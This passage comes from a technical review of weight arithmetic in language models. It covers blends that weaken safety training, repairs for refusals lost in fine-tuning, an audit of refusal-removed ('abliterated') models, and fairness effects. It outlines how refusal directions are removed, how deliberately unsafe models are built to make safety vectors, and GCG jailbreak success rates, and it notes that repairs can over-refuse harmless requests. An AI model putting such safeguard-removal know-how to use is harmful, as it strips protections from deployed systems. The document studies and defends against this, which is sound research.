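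The models' internals further complicate the size account. Choudhary and colleagues searched for the attention heads that each model needed. Attention heads control which earlier words a model draws on, and Gemma-3-1B has 104 of them. The grader needed 76 and the refuser 63, with 46 in common. In the plain average, 82% of the heads needed only by the refuser were still necessary, compared with 43% of those needed only by the grader. With matched data, this difference largely disappeared, yet grading still failed. Keeping the right heads in use was evidently not enough, because the merge had also changed the weights inside them.

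Cao and colleagues offer a different explanation for failed merges. They found that measures of conflict between the weights, including cosine similarity and differences in size, barely predicted which merges would fail. The distance between the models' internal representations of the same material predicted failure much better. This fits the Gemma results reasonably well, since grading failed with every method and with both refusers.

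The two Gemma skills also conflict at a more basic level, because one calls for grading a harmful prompt and the other for refusing it. The definition of weight disentanglement assumes that tasks share no inputs, which seems not to hold for this pair. Unless the prompt makes clear which response the user wants, no merging method could produce both behaviors. A developer who needs both skills could keep the grader as a separate model and use it to screen prompts.

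### Turning down instruction tuning

The Gemma merges halved two vectors at once, so they can't show what happens when an editor weakens safety training and changes nothing else. Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025), in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, tested something close to this. They took pairs of models published by the same developer, a base model straight from pre-training and its instruction-tuned version, which has had further training to follow instructions and behave safely. Then they blended the two in steps of 0.1:

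θ_new = θ_base + λ(θ_instruct − θ_base)

The main experiments used SLERP, but straight-line blending gave similar results.

Their aim was to improve calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy. A well-calibrated model is right about 70% of the time when it is 70% confident. To measure the mismatch, they sorted answers into groups by confidence and calculated the expected calibration error:

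ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in group b and N is the total number of answers. An ECE of 0 means perfect calibration. Instruction tuning greatly increased this error in every model tested. On one set of difficult science questions, the Gemma models' average confidence rose from around 40% to over 90%, while their accuracy changed little.

The table shows the results for Gemma-3-12B. The accuracy and ECE columns come from MMLU-Pro, a hard test of general knowledge and reasoning. ToxiGen is a hate-speech test on which higher scores are safer. WMDP is a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge, so lower scores are safer.

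| λ | Accuracy | ECE | Instructions followed | ToxiGen | WMDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base) | 42.4% | 0.024 | 19.4% | 43.2 | 56.2 |
| 0.5 | 44.1% | 0.265 | 47.5% | 43.3 | 58.8 |
| 0.7 | 43.2% | 0.352 | 55.5% | 54.6 | 58.5 |
| 0.9 | 41.4% | 0.430 | 76.2% | 58.2 | 58.3 |
| 1 (instruction-tuned) | 39.8% | 0.533 | 77.1% | 86.4 | 56.4 |

Blending with a λ of 0.5 gave half the calibration error of the instruction-tuned model and higher accuracy than either parent model. Hu and colleagues suggest 0.5 as a simple default for larger models.

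The ToxiGen score, however, dropped sharply when the blend moved even slightly away from the instruction-tuned model. Lowering λ from 1 to 0.9 reduced the instruction-following score by less than one point but removed about two thirds of the improvement that instruction tuning had made on ToxiGen. At the suggested default of 0.5, the ToxiGen score was back at the base model's level. Qwen2.5-7B lost all of its improvement at a λ of 0.9, falling from 82.8 to 58.1, below its base model's 60.3. An editor who checked only whether the blended model still followed instructions would have missed these drops.

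It is less clear what the ToxiGen score measures. Hu and colleagues describe it as a test of toxic writing, but they ran their evaluations with a standard testing program whose usual ToxiGen task asks the model whether a statement is hateful. The base Gemma model and the first three blends all scored exactly 43.2, as one would expect if they gave the same answer to every question. If Hu and colleagues used the usual task, the drop shows that the blended models became worse at recognising hate speech, not necessarily that they wrote more of it.

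Hazardous knowledge changed much less. Hu and colleagues describe the WMDP scores as stable, and the largest rise above the better-scoring parent was 2.4 points. But all nine Gemma blends and six of the nine Qwen blends scored higher than both of their parents. Blending also raised Gemma's general accuracy, and the same improvement probably helped it answer hazardous questions.

Hu and colleagues' results don't quite support their conclusion that no blend is less safe than its base model, which they call a "safety floor" because anyone can already download it. All nine Qwen blends scored 1.0 to 2.5 points below the base model on ToxiGen, and most scored above it on hazardous knowledge. These differences are small and may partly be noise, but a blend's safety evidently doesn't have to fall between that of its parents. Neither test measures whether a model refuses harmful requests, so the experiment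 can't show how quickly refusal weakens as λ falls.

Scaling the vector up didn't improve the model either. When Hu and colleagues raised λ from 1.1 to 2.0, the share of instructions followed fell from 75.4% to 10.3%, accuracy on hard maths problems fell from 55.1% to 0.6%, and calibration worsened.

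## Experiments that restore lost safety

Developers often fine-tune a safety-trained chat model for a particular job, and this can weaken its refusals even when the training data is harmless. In *A Unified Faithful Library for Auditing and Repairing Safety Drift*, Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026) measured this loss in four models with 3 to 8 billion weights. They fine-tuned separate copies on up to five kinds of ordinary data and tested each copy on seven sets of harmful requests. The average refusal rate fell in 15 of 16 cases.

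The size of the loss was hard to predict. Training on maths problems lowered the refusal rate by at most 5.6 percentage points, while training on general instructions lowered it by 26 to 44 points. Training on computer code made almost no difference to one model but cut another's refusal rate from 78.1% to 13.6%. Developers therefore have to test each fine-tuned model, even if the data looks harmless.

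Fine-tuning on ordinary examples can weaken a model's safety, possibly because refusal depends heavily on the first few words of an answer (Aliev, Hinojosa and colleagues, 2026, *HyperSafe*). Ordinary examples nearly always begin by helping, so training on them can easily change those first words. More safety training could repair the damage, but it takes suitable data and computing time, whereas weight arithmetic can repair it in seconds.

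### Adding a safety vector

A safety vector is the weights of a safety-trained model minus those of an unsafe counterpart. The repair adds some multiple of it to the fine-tuned model:

v = θ_safe − θ_unsafe

θ_new = θ_ft + λv

The unsafe counterpart usually doesn't exist, so the editor makes one by fine-tuning the safe model on harmful questions paired with answers that comply with them. A few hundred examples are enough. This repair therefore usually starts with building a dangerous model, which raises a separate ethical question.

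Adding v is the same as subtracting a vector for harmfulness, so the repair can damage other abilities, as other forms of negation can.

Bhardwaj, Do and Poria (2024), in *Language Models are Homer Simpson!*, called this repair RESTA and combined it with DARE, which thins out the vector. Overall, the share of harmful answers fell from 18.6% to 5.1% in models fine-tuned with small add-ons such as LoRA, and from 9.2% to 1.5% in fully fine-tuned models. On CATQA, a set of 550 harmful questions in 11 categories, it fell from 33.57% to 12.17% with add-ons and from 22.16% to 4.34% with full fine-tuning. The repaired models kept most of their performance on the new task.

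*Safety Arithmetic* (2024) removes a harm direction from the weights, then steers the activations towards safe answers while the model runs. The method is meant for original, fine-tuned and edited models.

### Averaging with the original model

A simpler repair needs neither an unsafe model nor any safety data. Farn, Su and colleagues (2024), in *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging*, averaged the fine-tuned model with the safe model it came from:

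θ_new = (1 − λ)θ_safe + λθ_ft

This is the same as scaling down the task vector, so it weakens both the wanted and unwanted effects of fine-tuning. It helps only if it reduces the harm more than the new skill. Farn and colleagues chose the λ that scored best on the new task, which was around 0.5 to 0.6. The table shows their results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Harmful answers were measured on HEx-PHI, a set of 330 harmful requests, and the original model gave harmful answers to 1.22% of them.

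| New task | Task score, original | Task score, fine-tuned | Task score, averaged | Harmful answers, fine-tuned | Harmful answers, averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.69 | 14.80% | 6.38% |
| Medical advice | 0.52 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 38.85% | 4.06% |
| Writing code | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 11.67% | 4.27% |
| Using software tools | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 3.45% | 2.44% |

The averaged models kept all the improvement on the new task and lost most of the added harm in three of the four cases. Other merging methods did less well. On medical advice, models merged with SLERP and DARE gave harmful answers 24.27% and 23.41% of the time, with a task score of 0.58.

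In a newer model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, averaging cut harmful answers from 9.79% to 1.92%, below the original model's 5.85%. A model that refuses more may also refuse more harmless requests, but Farn and colleagues didn't test for this. They also used only harmless training data, so their results may not hold for a model trained on harmful examples.

### Keeping only the part that matters for refusal

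Zhou, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *LSSF*, tackled this harder case. They wanted to add the part of a safety vector that affects refusal without the part that damages general ability. LSSF stands for low-rank safety subspace fusion, and it works on each weight matrix separately:

1. They fine-tune the safe model on 500 harmful questions with harmful answers, and subtract the result from the safe model. This gives a matrix V, the safety vector for that part of the network.
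2. They run 128 harmful questions, each followed by a refusal, through the safe model and record the layer's outputs. A singular value decomposition finds the directions in which these outputs vary, ordered from strongest to weakest. The singular value σ_i measures the strength of direction i.
3. They decide how many directions to keep. Direction i has a share p_i = σ_i² / Σσ_j² of the total variation, and it contributes −p_i log p_i to a total known as the entropy. They keep the strongest directions until these make up a chosen fraction η (eta) of the entropy.
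4. They build a matrix P that keeps whatever lies along the chosen directions, with extra weight on the strongest, and deletes the rest. The repaired matrix is W_new = W_ft + αPV, where α sets the strength.

Suppose a layer has three directions that hold 70%, 20% and 10% of the variation. They contribute 0.25, 0.32 and 0.23 to the entropy. The first two hold 90% of the variation but only 71% of the entropy, which is below the threshold of η = 0.9, so the method keeps all three. The rule tends to keep weak directions, and the number of directions it keeps differs from layer to layer.

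Zhou and colleagues compared LSSF with RESTA on models whose fine-tuning data included harmful examples. In the table, harmful answers are responses to CATQA questions that a safety classifier did not classify as safe. The medical score measures overlap with reference answers and has a maximum of 1.

| Model and task | Measure | Fine-tuned | RESTA | LSSF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, sorting questions by topic | Accuracy | 63% | 25% | 64% |
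| | Harmful answers | 88% | 38% | 1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, sorting questions by topic | Accuracy | 68% | 63% | 68% |
| | Harmful answers | 88% | 19% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, medical answers | Overlap | 0.44 | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| | Harmful answers | 88% | 3% | 1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, medical answers | Overlap | 0.44 | 0.34 | 0.42 |
| | Harmful answers | 85% | 5% | 5% |

These figures are impressive, but the comparison gives LSSF an advantage. Zhou and colleagues ran RESTA at full strength (λ = 1), while LSSF has adjustable settings for strength and the number of directions. A weaker RESTA edit might have reduced task performance much less.

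For both methods, the damage and the repair also came from unusually similar data. The harmful examples in the fine-tuning data were from the same collection as the 500 used to make the unsafe model. This made the safety vector's task easier than repairing damage from an unknown source.

A test on an undamaged model gives better evidence for the projection step. Zhou and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B to resist jailbreaks, which raised its refusal rate on AdvBench, another set of harmful requests, from 87% to 98% but lowered its instruction-following score from 81.65 to 35.01. When they added only the projected part of the weight change to the original model, it also refused 98% of the requests, and its instruction-following score was 81.88. They did not separately test whether the model refused harmless requests, but a model that had begun to refuse ordinary instructions would probably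 have had a lower instruction-following score.

Researchers still dispute whether safety generally occupies its own small set of directions. Seth and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Ponkshe and colleagues, which found that changes affecting safety can't be separated in this way from changes affecting ability.

### Strengthening the refusal direction

*Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes SPECTRA, a method that does not use an unsafe model. It takes a steering direction from the original model's activations and writes it into the fine-tuned model's weights. This is roughly the reverse of the method people use to remove refusal from models, and neither method is task arithmetic.

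To find the direction, they run harmful and harmless prompts through the original model and, at many places in the network, subtract the average activations for the harmless prompts from the average for the harmful ones. They then choose the resulting direction r that best controls refusal. Deleting r makes the model answer harmful prompts, and adding it can make the model refuse harmless ones.

Next, they run harmful prompts through the fine-tuned model and find the main directions in the output of a weight matrix W, much as LSSF does. A projection matrix Π (pi) keeps the part of an output that lies along those directions. The edit is

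W_new = W + α r rᵀ Π W

If the layer's old output was h, its new output is

h_new = h + α(rᵀΠh) r

The expression in brackets is a single number that measures how far the output already points towards refusal within the chosen directions. If that number is 5 and α is 0.1, the edit adds 0.5 times r. If it is zero, the edit adds nothing. Because the edit amplifies an existing signal, it probably does little against a prompt that hides its harmful purpose from the model.

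For harmless prompts, the number should be close to zero. The "low-rank" restriction can't guarantee this by itself, because it kept 2,096 or 3,096 of 4,096 directions in the Llama models. Much of the selectivity seems to come from r. At the end of the prompt, the original model's direction gave a much larger number for harmful prompts than for harmless ones, but the fine-tuned model's direction distinguished them only weakly.

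Chhabra and colleagues tested five public models that others had fine-tuned for medicine, law or finance. GCG is an automated attack that searches for a string of characters that makes the model comply when added to a harmful request. The subject column covers harmful requests from the model's own field. The last column gives the change in refusals of harmless instructions, in percentage points. All other figures are the percentage of requests that got a harmful answer, before and after the repair.

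| Model | Plain requests | With GCG | Requests from its subject | Harmless refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, medicine | 0 → 0 | 31 → 6 | 28.8 → 11.6 | +0.2 |
| Llama-2, law | 0 → 0 | 66 → 43 | 17.0 → 6.5 | −0.8 |
| Llama-2, finance | 0 → 0 | 62 → 47 | 8.5 → 7.1 | +0.1 |
| Gemma-2, medicine | 1 → 0 | 36 → 0 | 20.0 → 5.4 | +0.3 |
| Gemma-2, finance | 21 → 0 | 66 → 1 | 71.8 → 7.0 | +1.3 |

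The Llama models refused every plain request before the repair, so that test could not have detected their weakness. The GCG attack still succeeded on more than 40% of requests to the repaired law and finance versions. The Llama finance model's improvement on its own subject is about two requests out of 142. The Gemma results are much stronger. Chhabra and colleagues don't give the original models' scores on these tests, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement is restored safety and how much is new.

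Scores on medical, legal and financial tasks changed by about 3 points at most. The largest loss on a general test was 5 points, in the Gemma finance model. Refusals of harmless requests changed little, while a similar method called ROSI raised them by 7.5 points on average. But the 1,000 harmless instructions used in the test came from Alpaca, a collection of ordinary requests that also supplied the harmless prompts for finding r. Harmless requests that sound dangerous would have been a harder test.

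### What a common test finds

Each of these studies used its own damaged models and tests, so their figures can't be compared directly. Seth and colleagues built SafeTune, a software library that runs many repair methods on the same models and scores them in the same way. To make a safety vector, they train an ordinary chat model further on human preferences for helpful and harmless answers, then subtract the original model's weights from the new ones. The original model only has to be less safe than the new one, so the method doesn't require a deliberately unsafe model.

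The table gives average refusal rates on the seven sets of harmful requests. SafeGrad repeats the fine-tuning from the original model with a constraint that protects safety, so only someone who still has the training data can use it. NPO, the unlearning method, trains the damaged model against harmful answers.

| Model and training data | Original | Fine-tuned | Safety vector added | SafeGrad | NPO |
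|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, maths | 80.3% | 77.5% | 96.7% | 93.7% | 93.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, law | 80.3% | 51.9% | 72.8% | 93.6% | 82.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, code | 80.3% | 51.1% | 71.1% | 95.0% | 98.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, code | 78.1% | 13.6% | 68.0% | 89.0% | 99.1% |

Adding the vector recovered most of the lost refusals, but the three badly damaged models still fell short of the original. The slower methods did better on those three. The best three arithmetic repairs scored almost the same across eight models.

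A higher refusal rate isn't always better, since a model that refused everything would score 100%. The edit raised the maths model's refusal rate from 77.5% to 96.7%, far above the original model's 80.3%, so it added refusals that fine-tuning had never removed. Some may be refusals the original model should have made. SafeTune has a test of 1,320 harmless requests that sound alarming, which could show whether the model also became too cautious, but the published comparison doesn't include those scores.

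Task scores are as necessary as safety scores. SafeGrad raised the maths model's accuracy on school maths problems by 8.9 points compared with ordinary fine-tuning, while another method, SCRUB, reduced it to zero.

A medical example shows that an edit's strength matters a great deal. Seth and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B on 8,000 doctor-patient conversations, then chose a separate strength, λ, for each simple edit. SafeMerge, the third method, blends the model with a safer one only in layers where fine-tuning seems to have affected safety.

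| Model | HarmBench requests refused | AdvBench requests refused | Medical exam questions correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 87.0% | 96.0% | 52.5% |
| Fine-tuned | 57.5% | 81.5% | 50.6% |
| Safety vector, λ = 0.2 | 72.0% | 86.5% | 50.0% |
| RESTA, λ = 0.3 | 60.0% | 76.5% | 46.5% |
| SafeMerge | 72.0% | 92.0% | 53.1% |

The plain safety vector and SafeMerge took less than five seconds and recovered about half of the refusals lost on HarmBench. RESTA made the model worse on the other two measures. In a separate run, adding the plain vector at full strength cut the refusal rate to 13.5% and medical accuracy to 20.7%, below the 25% expected from guessing among four answers. At that strength, the model refused less than before the repair, even though the vector was meant to increase refusals, probably because the model could no longer respond sensibly to anything.

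### Whether refusing again means being safe again

A model can refuse most of the harmful requests in one test set but few of those in another. After medical fine-tuning, Llama-3.1-8B refused 79.5% of the requests in HarmBench but only 22.1% of those in AdvBench. A developer who tested only on HarmBench might have seen no need to restore the model's safety.

Some harms also have little to do with whether a model refuses requests. Seth and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 1,035 loan decisions, which lowered its refusal rate on general harmful requests from 91.5% to 87.5%. A weight repair raised the rate to 93.5%, above the original, and the model stayed good at judging loans. The repair fully succeeded by these measures.

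They then used prompts designed to draw out unfair lending decisions. The original model cited a protected characteristic, such as sex or religion, to justify its answer 66.7% of the time. Fine-tuning raised this rate to 95.8%, and the repair lowered it only to 91.7%. These percentages fit a test with 24 prompts, in which case the repair fixed one answer. Adding activation steering lowered the rate to 83.3%, still well above the original model's.

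This result is not surprising if the safety vector mostly contains a tendency to refuse. A loan model has to answer, and its answers have to be fair. Refusing more bomb-making requests does not stop it from rejecting an applicant because of her religion. To conclude that safety has returned, a developer would need to test for the harms that matter in the model's job, including with adaptive tests, in which the tester changes the prompts in response to the model.

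The repair also has to survive further fine-tuning, since the next customer may well fine-tune the model again. If harmless fine-tuning weakened the original model's refusals, it could weaken the repaired model's too. Seth and colleagues leave open whether repairs survive repeated rounds. A simple check would be to fine-tune the repaired model briefly on ordinary data and repeat the safety tests.

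### A repair that leaves the weights alone

HyperSafe leaves the fine-tuned model's weights unchanged to avoid damaging its skills. Aliev and colleagues attach a small side network that reads the model's activations and scores each prompt from 0 (safe) to 1 (harmful). Prompts that score above 0.5 get a refusal, and the fine-tuned model answers the rest exactly as before.

Training a new side network for every fine-tuned model would be slow. Aliev and colleagues trained side networks for 18 fine-tuned models, then trained a hypernetwork, a second network that produces side-network weights for a model from its average activations on 50 prompts. Producing the weights for a new model built on the same original takes less than a minute. The side network adds 3% to 4% to the model's size.

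The hypernetwork was tested on 12 fine-tuned versions each of Llama-3-8B and Qwen2-7B that were not used to train it. On BeaverTails, a set of harmful requests, the average share of harmful answers fell from 22.4% to 0.1% for Llama and from 19.2% to 0.1% for Qwen. Average task accuracy fell only from 69.3% to 68.5% for Llama and from 73.0% to 72.8% for Qwen. Results were equally good on AdvBench and HEx-PHI, whose requests were not used in training. All three sets consist of plain requests, so these results don't show how well the side network recognises jailbreaks.

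Aliev and colleagues report no separate test of harmless requests that sound dangerous. Task accuracy partly reflects how often harmless requests are blocked, since a blocked question counts as a wrong answer. For Llama, accuracy at sorting news articles fell from 94.1% to 90.6%, possibly because the side network blocked some of them. When they left out the part of the training that teaches the hypernetwork to let safe prompts through, harmful answers on four of the tasks fell from 0.1% to 0.0%, but average accuracy dropped from 61.6% to 48.9%.

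A repair kept in a separate side network is easy to adjust or replace, which suits a developer who runs the model on its own computers. It offers little protection for an open-weight model, because anyone who downloads the files can leave the side network out. A weight edit is harder to leave out because it is part of the model file, but users can still get around it by fine-tuning the model again or by using the unrepaired version if they have it.

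## Audits for effects nobody intended

Seth and colleagues discovered that their repaired loan model made unfair decisions only because they ran a test unrelated to refusal. An audit extends this idea to a finished model, in the form people would download or use. The auditor picks a behaviour that the editor was not trying to change and compares the edited model with the original. *Git Re-Basin* (2022), an early paper on merging, called in its ethics statement for thorough audits of this kind, to check whether merged models inherit the biases of the models they came from and whether they forget rare examples.

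### Stock predictions from refusal-removed models

People who publish models with refusals removed usually present them as otherwise unchanged. Fafuła (2026), in *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, tested this claim by having models predict whether a company's share price would rise or fall over the coming week, a task that gives them nothing to refuse. Such predictions are close to coin flips, so a more capable model has almost no advantage. A stable difference between two models given the same evidence therefore reflects their inclinations rather than their skill.

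Fafuła runs a simulated investment fund on the Warsaw Stock Exchange, staffed by language models. Four analysts write briefs on news, price patterns, company finances and the economy. Eight experts then argue in pairs for and against each stock, and a research director makes the prediction. For the audit, Fafuła saved the briefs and debates on 60 stocks over 18 weeks, from March to July 2026, and reran only the director's decision. In this "frozen pipeline", every model received the same text, so only the model making the decision differed.

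The audit compared two official releases, Google's Gemma-4-26B and Alibaba's Qwen3-30B, with versions of both, published by huihui-ai, that had refusal removed. Each model made five predictions per stock per week, for a total of 5,400 per model and 21,600 overall. The originals never refused, so any differences between their predictions and the edited models' can't come from questions the originals declined to answer.

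With each prediction, the model output a confidence score from 0 to 1, a time horizon and a one-sentence "confession" giving the best case against its decision. The table shows the edited model's result minus the original's.

| Measure | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions of a rise | +12.2 points (8.5 to 16.0) | +7.4 points (5.0 to 9.7) |
| Average stated confidence | −0.008 (−0.010 to −0.006) | +0.109 (0.097 to 0.120) |
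| Length of the confession | +4.0 words | +7.4 words |
| Uncertainty words per 100 words of confession | −0.95 | −2.17 |
| Decisions with a one-week horizon | −0.24 points | −42.0 points |

The brackets give 95% confidence intervals. Fafuła calculated them by resampling whole weeks, because 300 predictions made in the same week share much of the same news and are not independent.

The market rose by 15.4% during the test, but this can't explain the extra optimism, because the original and edited models received the same evidence. The gap also appeared in falling weeks, at 9.0 points for Gemma and 10.3 for Qwen, compared with 13.8 and 5.9 in rising weeks. The extra optimism came with no gain in forecasting skill. The edited Gemma model's predictions were better than the original's in rising weeks and worse in falling ones, as expected from a model that predicts more rises whatever the market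 does.

Qwen's average confidence rose by about a tenth of the scale, while Gemma's fell by less than a hundredth. Fafuła treats these opposite changes as the most surprising result, although Gemma's was much smaller. The share of Gemma's decisions with a confidence of 0.60 or less still rose from 16% to 30%, so many answers probably moved from just above 0.60 to just below it.

Fafuła argues that the edit did not simply free the models to speak more openly, because that should have raised confidence in both. Gemma's drop of only 0.008 is weak evidence for this argument. Alternatively, the training that teaches refusal may also teach general caution, so that removing refusal removes some of the caution. That would fit the extra optimism and the rarer words of doubt in both families. It would still be an unintended change for someone who uses the model to make decisions.

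### Planned tests and later choices

Researchers preregister a study by writing down its hypotheses and analysis before collecting the data, which prevents them from trying many analyses and reporting only the ones that worked. Fafuła preregistered three predictions: the edited models would express more optimism, give fewer low-confidence answers and show less doubt in the confessions.

Only the first prediction was clearly confirmed. The second prediction defined low confidence as 0.45 or less, but no model had confidence that low in more than 0.2% of its decisions. Fafuła chose the 0.60 cutoff after seeing the data, and at that cutoff Gemma moved in the opposite direction from the prediction.

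The third required a fixed list of words that express doubt, and Fafuła completed the list only after the run. When the list included only words of uncertainty, such as "risk" and "doubt", their rate fell in both model families. With concessive words such as "although" and "despite" added, the rate rose in Gemma from 4.47 to 4.90 per 100 words but still fell in Qwen. A researcher could therefore have reported either more or less doubt in Gemma, depending on the list. The edited models also wrote longer confessions, which lowers the rate of any word unless the model uses it more often.

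Fafuła discloses these departures and gives the results for each list, so readers can judge them. The findings about doubt and confidence are exploratory, so a new study would need to test them. The optimism finding has much stronger support. Fafuła ran the 20 large companies first and then the 40 medium-sized ones, and the gap appeared in both sets for both families.

### Errors in the published files

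An earlier pilot study had suggested that the edit removed the model's uncertainty, because its low-confidence answers had disappeared. But Fafuła had used copies of the two models compressed with different tools. With uncompressed files, the edited Gemma model gave more low-confidence answers than the original. The pilot had also suggested that predictions were unstable, with mixed answers across five tries in 45% of cases. In the clean experiment, this happened in only 5% to 9% of cases.

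Fafuła found a second error by checking the text each model received against the recorded number of tokens. The refusal-removed Gemma model came with an outdated chat template, a small file that determines how a program arranges instructions and questions before passing them to the model. The template garbled the director's instructions by enclosing them in brackets and turning line breaks into visible code. Fafuła discarded the run and collected all 5,400 decisions again with the original model's template. For Qwen, the token counts for the original and edited models matched in all 1,080 combinations of stock and week.

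Either error could have produced a publishable result that attributed an effect of compression or formatting to refusal removal. Zhu and colleagues had already found that prompt format alone could greatly change how much two task vectors seemed to interfere. An auditor who wants to isolate the effect of a weight edit has to correct such errors first. But someone who downloads the model also gets the faulty template, so the garbled instructions are part of what that user runs. A full audit could test the model both as released and with the errors corrected.

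The clean experiment still covers only one task, in Polish, with one role for the model. Fafuła notes that the optimism might be a general positivity unrelated to finance. All the edited models came from one publisher, whose procedure is not fully public, so they may differ from the originals in ways unrelated to refusals. Gemma may also have lost some ability. In 85% of cases, down from 95% before the edit, it named a concrete price or level that would change its conclusion. Qwen showed no such drop.

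Fafuła, an independent researcher, designed the fund, the test and the analysis alone. Fafuła published all 21,600 decisions and the analysis code, so others can recheck the statistics, but they can't rerun the decisions because the saved briefs and debates remain private.

### Two measures of fairness

An edit can also change how well a model works for different groups of people, and an average score can hide the change. In *On Fairness of Task Arithmetic*, Gomezjurado Gonzalez, Naganuma and colleagues (2025) used two common measures of disparity to study this in yes-or-no classifiers, mainly ones that detect hate speech in short texts.

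Demographic parity difference (DPD) is the gap between two groups' rates of positive answers, whether or not those answers are right. Equalized odds difference (EOD) is the larger of two gaps between the groups, one in their true positive rates (the share of hateful texts that the model flags) and the other in their false positive rates (the share of harmless texts that it flags). Both measures run from 0 to 1, and lower values mean less disparity.

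Suppose a filter checks 100 comments about men and 100 about women:

| | About men | About women |
|---|---|---|
| Hateful comments flagged | 12 of 20 (60%) | 32 of 40 (80%) |
| Harmless comments flagged | 8 of 80 (10%) | 6 of 60 (10%) |
| All comments flagged | 20% | 38% |
| Correct decisions | 84% | 86% |

DPD = |0.20 − 0.38| = 0.18

EOD = max(|0.60 − 0.80|, |0.10 − 0.10|) = 0.20

Accuracy differs by only 2 points, so comparing accuracy does not reveal that the filter misses twice as large a share of the hateful comments about men.

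Neither measure is enough by itself. A perfect filter would flag 20% of the comments about men and 40% of the comments about women, so its EOD would be 0 but its DPD would be 0.20, which is worse than the flawed filter's. A useless filter that flagged nothing would score 0 on both measures.

### Adding vectors from different groups

Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues divided their training data by gender or race and fine-tuned a separate copy of the model on each group's data. They then added all the task vectors to the original model, scaled by a single coefficient λ. They compared this with full fine-tuning, which trained one model on all the data together. Their main experiment used LLaMA-2-7B and 6,898 short texts labelled by gender or racial group.

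Adding the vectors was fairer than full fine-tuning for five of seven gender groups and three of eight racial groups. That total, eight of fifteen, is about what chance would give, so the counts alone don't favour either method. Some groups were also tiny. The smallest gender group had 59 texts in the whole dataset, so a few changed answers could noticeably change its scores.

The study also covered toxic comments and a test of whether a photograph shows someone over 30. The table gives accuracy and the EOD of the worst-off group, mostly as 95% confidence intervals.

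| Model and groups | Accuracy, full fine-tuning | Accuracy, vectors added | Worst EOD, full fine-tuning | Worst EOD, vectors added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2, gender | 79–85% | 80–88% | 0.00–0.18 | 0.00–0.09 |
| LLaMA-2, race | 79–90% | 80–87% | 0.00–0.07 | 0.00–0.13 |
| DistilBERT, gender | 95% | 94% | 0.62–0.64 | 0.34 |
| DistilBERT, race | 95% | 94% | 0.26–0.35 | 0.13 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, gender | 88–89% | 81–82% | 0.06–0.08 | 0.13–0.14 |
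| Image model, gender | 85–86% | 72–74% | 0.14–0.19 | 0.09–0.14 |
| Image model, race | 85–86% | 72–74% | 0.18–0.27 | 0.17–0.23 |

The LLaMA-2 intervals overlap, so that experiment doesn't establish a difference. Adding vectors did best with DistilBERT, a small language model, where the disparity was about half as large and accuracy was one point lower. With Qwen, adding vectors was worse on both measures in the table. The image model became fairer across gender groups but lost about 12 points of accuracy. A less accurate classifier can have smaller gaps between groups simply because it distinguishes less between inputs.

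In slides for a 2026 conference, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues summarise the LLaMA-2 result as "consistently reducing bias". Their results support a weaker claim, that adding vectors can reduce disparity in some models and that its effect has to be tested in each one.

### When one group's vector hurts another

In another experiment, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues added a single group's vector to the fully fine-tuned LLaMA-2 model. They chose groups that had fared worst under full fine-tuning (men, women, Asian and Native American). Adding the men's or the Asian vector lowered average disparity. Adding the women's vector improved accuracy on texts about trans women, but fairness for men tended to get worse as λ increased. Adding the Native American vector raised both average DPD and average EOD while accuracy barely changed. Adding a badly served group's vector to help that group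 could therefore increase overall disparity.

The average can also improve while results for a large group get worse. In the slides' group-by-group results, apparently for the men's vector, DPD averaged across the seven gender groups fell from 0.074 to 0.059 at a λ of 0.2. For women, who account for 58% of the gender texts, it rose from 0.088 to 0.103, and accuracy fell from 75.7% to 73.4%. Women's DPD rose and fell as λ increased further, and was down to 0.050 at a λ of 1. Someone choosing λ from the average alone could easily pick a value that made the model worse for women.

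In a similar example from speech recognition, Bravo-Bravo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *InterCorrect*, fine-tuned copies of part of a speech model on speech from 18 groups, defined by age, gender, ethnicity, socioeconomic background and first language. They merged the copies and added correction vectors for speakers who belonged to two selected groups. The best version lowered the word error rate, roughly the number of mistakes per 100 words, from 7.38% to 5.13%, but the gap between the best-served and worst-served groups grew for both age and socioeconomic background.

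Although the gap between age groups widened, their average error fell from 7.07% to 4.71%, so every group may have benefited, some more than others. Whether that counts as fairer depends on whether one compares each group with the others or with its own earlier result.

### The bound on disparity

Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues also offer a theorem to explain why disparity in their main experiment tended to fall as λ rose. It gives each group g its own coefficient λ_g and task vector τ_g:

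DPD ≤ U, where U = 2L Σ |λ_g − 1| × ‖τ_g‖

Here ‖τ_g‖ is the length of the vector, and L is the most that the model's score can change for each unit of distance its weights move. A related bound covers EOD:

EOD ≤ EOD_balanced + 4√((B₀ + B₁)U)

B₀ and B₁ limit how many scores can lie close to the threshold between yes and no. As every λ_g approaches 1, U shrinks to zero.

The argument starts from a balanced model assumed to have a DPD of exactly zero. Moving the weights away from that model changes each group's average score by at most L times the distance. The gap between two groups is therefore at most 2L times the distance, and the lengths of the task vectors limit that distance.

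The theorem requires a DPD of zero at a λ of 1, which is hard to defend because it assumes that the groups' data are identical except for the group label. In the comment filter example, 20% of the comments about men and 40% of those about women were hateful, so even a perfect filter had a DPD of 0.20. The LLaMA-2 experiment doesn't fit the assumption either, since the average DPDs in the slides at a λ of 1 are between about 0.04 and 0.07.

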